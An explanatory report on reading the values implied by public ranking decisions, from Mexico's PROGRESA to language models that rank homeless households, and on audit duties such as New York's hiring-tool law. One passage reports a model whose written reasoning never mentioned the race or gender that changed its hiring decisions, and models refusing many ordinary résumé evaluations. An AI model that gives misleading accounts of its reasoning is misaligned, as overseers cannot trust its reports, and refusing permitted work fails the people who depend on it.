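- xᵢ stands for the characteristics that the policy might favour, such as income or family size.
- w(xᵢ) is the welfare weight of a household with those characteristics.
- Δvᵢⱼ is the change the programme causes in outcome j for household i, such as its consumption or its children's sick days.
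- bⱼ is the value the policy places on one unit of outcome j.
- a is the value of serving a household regardless of any measured outcome.

Finally, the analyst looks for the values of w, b and a that best explain the observed order. No real ranking fits such a formula perfectly, so the model allows for some chance. It fills the places from the top, and household i gets the next place with probability

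**exp(ΔSᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(ΔSₖ)**

where k runs over all the households that do not have a place yet, including i. A computer then finds the values that make the whole order most probable.

In an invented example, the programme is worth 3 units to household A, which is indigenous, and 2 units to household B, which is not. There is one outcome, with b = 1 and a = 0. If A comes first because serving it has more value, then A's weight times 3 is more than B's weight times 2, so A's weight is more than two-thirds of B's. The order is therefore consistent with a preference for A, equal weights, or a discount of less than a third on A's gains.

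More households narrow the range. Suppose C is also indigenous, would gain 2.4 units and comes after B. The weight on indigenous households' gains must then be less than 2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.83, times the weight on B's. The two comparisons together put the weight between 0.67 and 0.83 of B's, so the ranking gives indigenous households' gains less weight than B's even though an indigenous household came first. With a weight of 0.75, A's weighted gain is 2.25 and B's is 2, and the probability formula gives A a 56% chance of coming ahead of B.

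This reasoning works only if A and C have the same weight. They have to differ in something that affects how much they gain but that the policy would not reward for its own sake. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. For PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues relied on fine details of household makeup, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did favour households with more women of that age, the method could wrongly count that preference as a response to larger gains.

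### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score. Officials first classified each household as poor or not poor by its income per person. They then used a statistical procedure to reproduce that classification from characteristics such as language, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings reviewed the resulting list and changed a few cases. For the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages joined the programme in 1998 and another 186 had to wait until 2000, so researchers could estimate how much the payments helped.

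The 2022 analysis covers 6,642 households with at least one child aged five or under and one aged 6 to 16. On average, PROGRESA raised consumption per person by about 14% and reduced sick days slightly, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

If every household had gained the same, the ranking would have implied a weight 47% higher for indigenous households than for others. Björkegren and colleagues accounted for the actual gains and found that the ranking was consistent with a weight 11.7% lower (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 19% lower). Indigenous households ranked high, but equal weights would have ranked them higher because of how much they gained.

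The researchers also surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021 and 429 in 2023. Respondents divided money between pairs of households that differed in one characteristic. Someone who finds 100 pesos for an indigenous household as good as 107 pesos for another gives the indigenous household a 7% higher weight. The table shows all the published estimates converted to percentages.

| Effect on a household's weight | Ranking, 2022 analysis | Residents, 2021 | Ranking, 2025 analysis | Residents, 2023 |
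|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 11.7% lower | 6% lower | 16% lower | 7% higher |
| Income 1% higher | 0.14% lower | 0.20% lower | 0.19% lower | 0.07% lower |
| One more person | 5.7% higher | 1.6% higher | 11% higher | 1.5% higher |
| Household head with more schooling | 32.8% lower | 6% lower | 52% lower | 6% lower |

"More schooling" means high school in the 2022 analysis and middle school in the 2025 one. The 2022 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 56% lower to 2% higher, because only about 30 household heads (roughly 0.5%) had finished high school.

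### Did the ranking match what people wanted?

In 2022, Björkegren and colleagues described the ranking's weights as similar to residents' preferences because the only statistically significant difference concerned the age of the household head. This is weak evidence of a match because the estimates were so imprecise. The 2025 estimates are more precise, and the intervals for the ranking and the residents do not overlap for four of the five characteristics, all except income. The ranking's weights and residents' preferences both favoured larger households and less educated household heads, but the ranking's weights did so far more strongly. For indigenous households, the two had opposite signs.

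VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents the disagreement over indigenous households as a mismatch that the government could now correct. However, residents in the 2021 survey leaned slightly the other way, though well within the margin of error. The surveys also took place more than 20 years after officials designed the score, and the first sampled only computer users, so they are better evidence of what some Mexicans want now than of what the government intended in 1997.

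Policy documents from the time, which are closer to a statement of intent, emphasised reducing poverty and improving the health and education of poor children. But in the 2025 estimates, less than 1% of the programme's implied value comes from its effects on health and schooling, while 45% comes from consumption and 55% from simply providing the transfer.

Officials may still have cared about children's health. Parents decide how to spend the money, and the method assumes that they spend it as they think best. Any value that the policy and the parents share is therefore included in a, the value of simply giving them money. The coefficient b measures only how far the policy's valuation of an outcome differs from the parents'. A coefficient near zero for sick days could mean that officials trusted parents to look after their children. The estimates for health and schooling are too imprecise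 to support much more than that.

The low weight on indigenous households is even harder to interpret as an intention. Officials fitted the score to an income-based classification, which didn't require anyone to decide how much an indigenous household's welfare should count. They also couldn't have used the trial's results, because the score had already determined who was eligible for the payments. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that implied values can differ from a policymaker's own if the policymaker had different beliefs about who would benefit. The weight alone therefore doesn't show that anyone wanted it, though a government that learns of it can change the ranking.

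### How the analyst's choices affect the answer

In the 2025 paper, the sign of the indigenous weight depends on how the researchers measure gains in consumption. The main analysis uses percentage gains. When the researchers checked the result using gains in pesos instead, the weight became positive.

In an invented example, a payment raises an indigenous household's monthly consumption from 100 to 130 pesos per person, and another household's from 300 to 345. The indigenous household gains twice as much in percentage terms, 30% against 15%, so it can rank first without any extra weight. In pesos it gains 30 against 45, so the ranking would have to give its gain at least 1.5 times the weight to put it first. Using percentages treats an extra peso as worth more to a poorer household. That view is defensible, but it is a value judgement the analyst has made before using the method to measure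 any values.

The sign also became positive when the researchers used only each household's eligibility instead of its exact rank. Analyses that left out consumption gave weights close to those in the raw ranking, which favours indigenous households. In 2022 the researchers concluded that these households had a lower weight. In 2025 they mainly conclude that the weight was not higher, which has better support but still depends on counting consumption gains in percentages. In almost all versions that include consumption, larger gains explain much of the priority that indigenous households received.

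The method also assumes that any effects of PROGRESA left out of the analysis are zero or that the policy does not value them. For example, other research found that families invested some of the money, which could raise their later living standards but reduce their consumption now. If a policy favours households that are likely to invest, an analysis that leaves out investment will attribute the preference to some other characteristic of those households.

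The same problem can hide discrimination. If officials favour one ethnic group and the analyst leaves ethnicity out, the estimates may instead show a preference for the income level common in that group. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including both the characteristics that ought to matter and those that raise concerns about bias.

Another difficulty is that the method requires an estimate of how much the programme would have helped the people it refused. About 14% of the ranked households were ineligible and never received payments in the trial, so the researchers extrapolated from eligible households. The results were similar when they left out the ineligible households. That is reassuring for PROGRESA, but a programme that refuses most applicants would require much more extrapolation, unless its trial randomly gave the benefit to some of the people it would otherwise refuse.

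### Other values that fit the same decisions

Several explanations can fit the same ranking even when the gains are correct. In the example of households A, B and C, suppose the policy also assigns 3 units of value to serving any household, regardless of its gain. The total values before weighting become 6, 5 and 5.4. The same ranking now implies that the indigenous weight is between 0.83 and 0.93 of B's, instead of between 0.67 and 0.83. With thousands of households, an analyst can estimate this extra value along with the weights, but only if the exclusion restriction holds. Otherwise, a model in which gains don't matter can fit the ranking equally well.

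The way a decision-maker adds up benefits can vary as well as the weights. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to learn both from past choices, using the formula

**M = (Σᵢ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p)**

Here uᵢ is the benefit to person i, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and p determines how much inequality matters. When p = 1, M is a weighted average. As p falls, small benefits count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters.

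Suppose a council chooses a plan that gives two people 3 units each over one that gives the first person 6 and the second 2. The council may give both people equal weight and care only about the worse-off one. Or it may care about the weighted average and give the second person more than three times the first person's weight. Both explanations fit the choice, but they would lead to different decisions in some other cases.

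Pardeshi and colleagues prove that such a decision-maker's choices can be predicted well from enough comparisons, provided the benefits are known and the formula has the right form. For d people with unknown weights, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to d × log d. But the values can remain uncertain even when the choices are predicted well. In simulations where the true p was negative, the estimates of p varied considerably, possibly because changing p in that range barely affected the model's fit. The benefits in these simulations came from models of the preferences of 18 people involved with a US food charity, but the researchers generated the choices by computer, so the method has not been tested on a real decision-maker's record.

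Asking people directly has a similar limit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves a minimum number of questions for finding someone's weights. For example, five questions with three possible answers each produce at most 3⁵ = 243 patterns of answers, which is too few to tell 300 sets of weights apart. An interviewer can ask more questions, but someone studying old decisions has only the cases that came up.

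An analyst can have the software rank any number of invented cases, but even complete knowledge of its behaviour would not show which values it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine a unique combination of goals and a way of pursuing them. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. In the three-household example, an office that gives indigenous households a weight of 0.75 produces the same ranking as one that weights everyone equally but believes that indigenous households gain a quarter less than they actually do. Better information would correct the second office's ranking, but the first office would have to change its values. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out what the officials believed, for example from planning documents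 or interviews.

### Could it check a learned system?

Computer scientists have started to take up the idea. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, first posted in 2025, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that developers should design systems for social settings to maximise weighted benefits, with weights that a public authority or other planner chooses. They point out that ordinary training already implies a set of weights, because training for accuracy gives correct predictions equal weight for everyone. In a benefits office, wrongly flagging a parent who then can't pay the rent would count the same as wrongly flagging an applicant with savings.

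Rosenfeld and Xu also suggest working backwards from a system to the welfare function it serves, which could reveal whether a policy achieves its stated goals. They cite the PROGRESA study as one way to do this but do not do it themselves. No one appears to have published such an analysis of a modern machine-learning system in public use. PROGRESA comes closest, since officials fitted its score to data and CDEP's *What Do Policies Value?* (2023), a Columbia University project page, calls the selection "algorithmic targeting".

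The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost would be a good candidate for reading values back from decisions. It ranked Black patients lower than equally ill White patients. If a trial showed that both groups gained as much from extra care, the ranking would imply a lower weight on Black patients' health. The trial would have to offer extra care to some patients with low scores, and nobody could infer the benefits of that care from past costs alone.

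The IRS's selection of tax returns would be harder to analyse. An audit usually burdens the person audited, so the analyst would have to put a value on the recovered money and on deterring other people from cheating. The basic method also assumes that every household costs the same to serve. That was nearly true of PROGRESA's payments, but audits cost the IRS far more when the claimant has a substantial business.

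For benefits such as cash, housing or medical care, an authority could use the method before adopting a new score. Mexico changed PROGRESA's score in 2003 to give higher priority to older and smaller households. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the new score also implied a weight about 6% higher for indigenous households and reduced the extra weight on poorer ones. The government already had the trial data by then, so officials could in principle have calculated both effects in advance and considered whether they wanted them.

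## Can a general-purpose language model be checked against a public authority's priorities?

PROGRESA ranked households with a formula that officials had fitted to survey data. A housing agency can now skip that work and give a large language model two households' files with a written request, known as a prompt, asking which household should come first. The agency needs no labelled cases of its own. The model's developer has already trained it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, then trained it further to follow instructions.

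A general-purpose model has the advantage that it isn't trained on the agency's old decisions, so it doesn't learn their prejudices through training. But the agency usually can't examine the text and later training that shaped the model, and it has no training files to reweight. The wording of the prompt also largely determines what the model prioritizes, as the choice of target does in other systems. "Most vulnerable" could mean the sickest household or the one that has been homeless longest, and a model will produce an answer even if the agency hasn't decided which it means. If the vendor replaces the model, the same prompt may produce different decisions.

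### Homeless households in St. Louis

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models would rank 1,584 households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis, using real assessments from 2021 to 2024. The assessments included a medical frailty score and a score from the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire about housing history, health and social support. To keep the files confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek's deepseek-llm-7b-chat, on their own computers.

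Language models are unreliable at ranking a long list all at once, so the researchers presented two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme with case management. They covered about 40% of all possible pairs, then combined the answers with a method called Rank Centrality. It uses a random walk between households that moves only from the loser of a comparison to the winner. Each household's score is the share of time the walk spends there, so a win over a household that often wins counts for more.

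The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model. The table shows Spearman correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the first and second runs.

| | Single adults (325) | Families (698) | Young people (561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
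| Llama against VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Two runs of the same model on the same files often produced very different rankings. The models also differed. Llama tended slightly to reverse the official order, while DeepSeek tended slightly to follow it. Correlations with the frailty score were between −0.03 and 0.16. The researchers also estimated which questionnaire answers most influenced each ranking. For families, the most influential answer was moving from one friend's couch to another in Llama's first ranking and living in a car in its second.

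The official scores are also disputed. Critics argue that the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. It also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. Pokharel and colleagues calculated how often each ranking placed a household that received intensive housing help above one that did not, where 50% is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT did so 69% of the time, the frailty score 60%, Llama 62% and DeepSeek 51% to 52%. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 51% and 57%. Decisions also depended on which housing was available at the time, so no ranking could have predicted them very well.

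A low correlation with the official scores therefore does not prove that the models were wrong, but the disagreement between runs is a fault by any standard. If two runs correlate at only 0.25, neither is likely to correlate at more than about √0.25 = 0.5 with any fixed standard. For DeepSeek's rankings of young people, this limit is below 0.2.

Part of the disagreement with the official scores may come from the prompt, which mentioned "household need" but did not include the rule the scores are meant to serve, that the most vulnerable household comes first. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave eight models ten published pairs of household profiles. When the prompt included only predictions of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven models consistently chose the lower-risk household for transitional housing, while GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently chose the higher-risk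 one. An agency that upgraded from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 could have reversed its priorities without changing its prompt.

### More consistent rankings in 2026

The same team returned to the St. Louis files in June 2026 with *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026). They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, along with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added 500 emergency department patients. This time, two runs of the same model agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau between about 0.85 and 0.93. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At 0.90, one pair in 20 changes order between runs.

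Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama was the same model as before. Its agreement between runs had been 0.13–0.25 by Spearman correlation and was now 0.88–0.92 by tau, even though tau usually gives lower figures for the same data. The researchers had revised the prompt to make the answers more consistent. The new prompt defined vulnerability, allowed ties and asked for a short explanation, which they found helped.

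The definition also included a value judgment. Under it, a household was more vulnerable if, after receiving help, it was more likely to need homelessness services again within two years. This ranks households by their remaining risk, not by how much the help would reduce that risk. A city that wanted to prevent as much homelessness as possible might need a different prompt.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether each model contradicted itself within a run. If it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, no ranking can fit all three answers. Three comparisons have eight possible combinations of answers, and two of them are circular like this, so flipping a coin would produce a circle in 25% of cases. For a long list, the coefficient of consistency is approximately

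**ζ = 1 − 4r**

where r is the share of triples that are circular. The coefficient ζ (zeta) is 1 if there are no circles and about 0 for coin flips. On the family files, ζ was 0.87 for Llama and 0.79 for Qwen, which means that about 3% and 5% of triples were circular. Yet Qwen's rankings of families were more stable between runs, with a tau of 0.93 against Llama's 0.88. Combining many comparisons can produce a stable list from contradictory answers, but a household's place then depends partly on how the method resolves the contradictions.

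The researchers recommend starting with about 30 cases and comparing all 435 pairs. If ζ is low, more comparisons won't make the answers less contradictory. If ζ is high but the ranking still changes between runs, more comparisons should help.

A program that ranked households alphabetically would score perfectly on both measures. The follow-up did not compare its rankings with official scores or caseworkers' decisions, and Pokharel and colleagues note that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. Both studies also ranked the real files with small models, which are much weaker than the leading ones, so their results don't show how well the leading models would do.

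### Case notes, summaries and eligibility

Agencies also use language models to read and write case files, which can affect decisions indirectly. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families in its system too long. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to look for notes about progress towards each family's goals. The model could help staff follow a case, but it failed when recognising a change required social-work judgement, which was where staff most wanted support.

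A task given to a language model can have a clear answer key. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a yes-or-no question: whether a note shows progress towards a particular activity. Researchers had checked this task against 6,031 hand-labelled notes on 100 families.

An agency can test whether a model's summary of a case record changes with the person's gender, even though there is no single correct summary. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had models summarise both. Llama 3 8B showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma 7B put more emphasis on men's physical and mental health and played down women's needs more often. Care depends on recorded need, so a caseworker who read only the summary might offer a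 woman less care. Rickman also discarded one of the tools for measuring the summaries' tone because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

Such checks seem uncommon. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools. According to Local Government Lawyer, it found that the tools saved time but that current approaches to evaluating them were "limited and light-touch". The institute's Imogen Parker calls for regulation, testing and guidance (Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*).

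Even an accurate description of a case may not lead to the right decision. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 35 physicians and psychologists on decisions about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well patients functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about who should get support. With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a real association. The models rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts rated themselves, but the models' self-ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

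A caseworker who makes the final decision may not correct a model's bias. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Fisher and others in which people who used a biased model shifted their decisions about public resources towards its bias, largely without noticing.

### Do instructions against bias work?

The simplest way to debias a language model is to tell it to ignore race and gender. The best evidence on this comes from hiring, where researchers can change the name on a résumé and nothing else.

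Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions. In simple tests, the instructions reduced bias to almost nothing. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With the same instructions still in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points between the interview rates of Black and white applicants. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants.

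Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) This matters for public agencies, which often have far more applicants than places. The written reasoning did not help reveal the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

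Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a similar result with Japanese résumés and five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. On a ten-point scale, candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher than otherwise identical candidates with male names. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced the gap only to 0.137, which was not a statistically significant change. Replacing names with a placeholder almost eliminated the gap, which was inevitable because it made the male and female versions identical. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés without names.

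Real files contain other clues to a person's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies bias from subtle sociocultural markers, such as hobbies and languages, in anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

A more effective remedy changes the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors for texts about each of two groups and used the difference to find a direction, u, that corresponds to race or gender. They then changed each vector v to

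**v′ = v − (v · u − b)u**

where v · u is the vector's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' average positions are 1 and 3, the edit moves every vector to 2 along that direction and leaves the rest of it alone. This typically reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. The cost was a drop of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an agency can apply it to an open model on its own computers but not to one that it reaches through a vendor's service.

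The direction of bias can depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions of the same résumés, whether the prompt described a regular recruiter or a senior expert. Some of that gap came from gendered descriptions the researchers had added, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. An agency should therefore test the kind of output it will use, such as a score, a payment or a summary.

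### A test an agency could run

Suppose a housing agency wants a language model to identify families who need urgent help. It first needs a fixed set of cases with agreed answers. It could take 400 old files, remove the original decisions and ask several experienced caseworkers to apply the written priority to each file independently. If they agree on 300, those files become the answer key. The other 100 show where the priority is unclear, and the agency should decide what it wants in those cases before using a model on them. It should also keep all the files out of the vendor's training data.

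If the model gives the agreed answer in all 300 cases, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. At an agency with 20,000 applications a year, the model could still make up to 200 errors, and more if some applications are of the kinds that caseworkers disagreed about. A case the model refuses to answer should count as a failure.

The agency should run each case several times with the full prompt that staff will use. Vendors often provide a setting called temperature that controls randomness. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so exact repetition would make it look more dependable than it is. The agency should also reverse the order of the two households in a comparison and make small changes in wording that shouldn't affect the answer.

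Next, the agency can change names, pronouns and other signs of a person's group. If replacing men's names with women's added a flag to 3% of files and removed one from 1%, a net difference of 2 percentage points, the agency would need about 780 files for an 80% chance of detecting it. This test takes far fewer files than the 3,800 of each sex needed to detect a 2-point gap between real men and women, because it compares each file with an altered copy of itself. It measures only the effect of the changed details, so it would miss a disadvantage that arises because, for example, women more often stay with relatives and the model treats that as secure housing.

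When the vendor updates the model, the agency should repeat all these tests and compare the old and new answers case by case. Suppose both versions give the agreed answer in 270 of the 300 cases, but the new one corrects 20 errors and makes 20 new ones. Accuracy is still 90%, yet 40 families get a different answer. If most of the new errors concern large families, the update has changed whom the agency helps. The agency can make this comparison only if the vendor identifies each version and keeps the old one available for a while. The agency also needs to test the model on some files it has never used to improve the prompt, since repeated revisions can produce a prompt that works well only on the test cases.

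Passing the test would show that one version of the model, with one prompt, applies the priority to files like these much as the caseworkers do, and that the changed details make little difference. The agency would still have to check live cases.

An answer key can also help show whether the test reflects the value the authority meant. Councillors may struggle to choose between two error rates, but they can read 20 cases and say which answers they disagree with. If the caseworkers ranked a family sleeping on a relative's floor as low priority because it had no tenancy to lose, the council could object and change the written priority.

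## Do duties to audit and disclose produce real checks?

A housing agency that tests its language model on 300 agreed cases usually does so by choice. Governments have begun to make some checks compulsory by requiring audits, impact assessments and entries in public registers. Four of the main duties are:

| Duty | Who must comply | What they must check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | How often a tool favours applicants of each sex and race | Since July 2023 |
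| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal agencies | Likely effects on rights, fairness and accountability | Introduced in 2019 |
| US rules for high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Likely harm, performance, staff training and appeals | Deadline in April 2026 |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed systems | Risks, human oversight, performance after launch and effects on fundamental rights | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

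None of the four sets a maximum gap between groups.

The EU's high-risk category includes software for hiring and for deciding who can receive public benefits. Providers must manage the risks of such a system, document its design, allow for human oversight and monitor it after launch. A public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes the people the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what staff will do if they are harmed.

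These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring software and other listed uses, as Galdón-Clavell notes, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Evidence on how well such duties work therefore has to come from elsewhere, above all New York.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

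Local Law 144 mostly binds private employers, but researchers have studied it more closely than any similar duty on public bodies. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects, or the share who score above the median, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, which is the threshold in the American guidelines.

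The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can keep using it, provided the employer publishes the figure.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

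For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell cites their result as 5% of "covered employers", but nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

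Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers may have published mainly the favourable audits. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination under federal law. A lawyer may therefore advise that withholding the audit would cost less, since the city's maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year.

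### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

This finding is compatible with the earlier one because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. With two sexes, seven racial groups and their 14 combinations, a full audit has 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A supplier could truthfully report that nearly all of its ratios pass even when a critic is right that the tool falls short for some group.

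Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.96, and the sex of another 30 applicants is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the possible range for a group with x missing people as

**selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)**

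If all 30 missing people were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 48 ÷ 130, or 37%, and their ratio would fall to 0.74. If all 30 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. In audits that gave the number of missing people, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing people were spread across groups like everyone else, the figure was 28%.

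Some audits relied little on data from real applicants. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with few or none of its own applicants. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and without knowing the job, a reader can't judge whether the tool looks for the right qualities.

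Auditors applied even the formula inconsistently. Dividing by the highest rate can't produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

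### Who checked the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and relies on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

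DCWP found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

The 17 problems are possible breaches of the law and don't show that 17 tools discriminated. But the comparison is good evidence that a regulator can receive the right documents and still miss most of the problems in them.

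### When agencies classify their own systems

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI in an annual inventory. Under the current rules, a use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people. Agencies must answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals for each high-impact use they have deployed. They don't have to answer those questions for other uses, so an agency's own classification determines how much it has to disclose.

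*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. The entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers matched them by title and description and checked uncertain pairs by hand. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were outside the high-impact category in 2025.

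The rules required a written justification for 16 of the 44 changes. The other 28 went straight to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and 18 of those had no explanation. Some of the 44 changes may have been correct, but a reader has little to judge them by. In the whole 2025 inventory, all 32 Justice Department entries that needed a justification used the same sentence, which restated the official definition. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the department's entries. One office classified it as high-impact and another did not.

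Agencies left many required answers blank. Of the deployed high-impact uses, 45% had no answer about potential impacts, and nearly all of those blanks came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, but in 2025 it left the question about demographic features blank. The department completed its risk-management answers for most uses after the April 2026 deadline, so some blanks were delays. It moved the remaining uses into categories that no longer required answers.

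Even a full entry would rarely let someone check a claim about equal treatment. Agencies state in the inventory whether they have assessed a system's impact, but a "yes" doesn't show which groups they compared or how large the gaps were. The 2025 version also dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

### What public registers reveal

An algorithm register lists the systems that public bodies use, usually with a short description of each. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 69 such registers and similar repositories worldwide by 2024.

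Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. The register is separate from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment that agencies already had to complete before deploying an automated decision system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learned to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes.

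One entry in the government's register describes a border agency tool that uses 28 collections of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. To find out whether the tool wrongly flags some nationalities more than others, a traveller would need error rates by nationality. The register fields that Das and colleagues list cover a system's purpose, users, data, developer and results, but the results are mostly intended benefits, such as a smaller backlog. The government plans to replace the register with a second version by the end of 2026.

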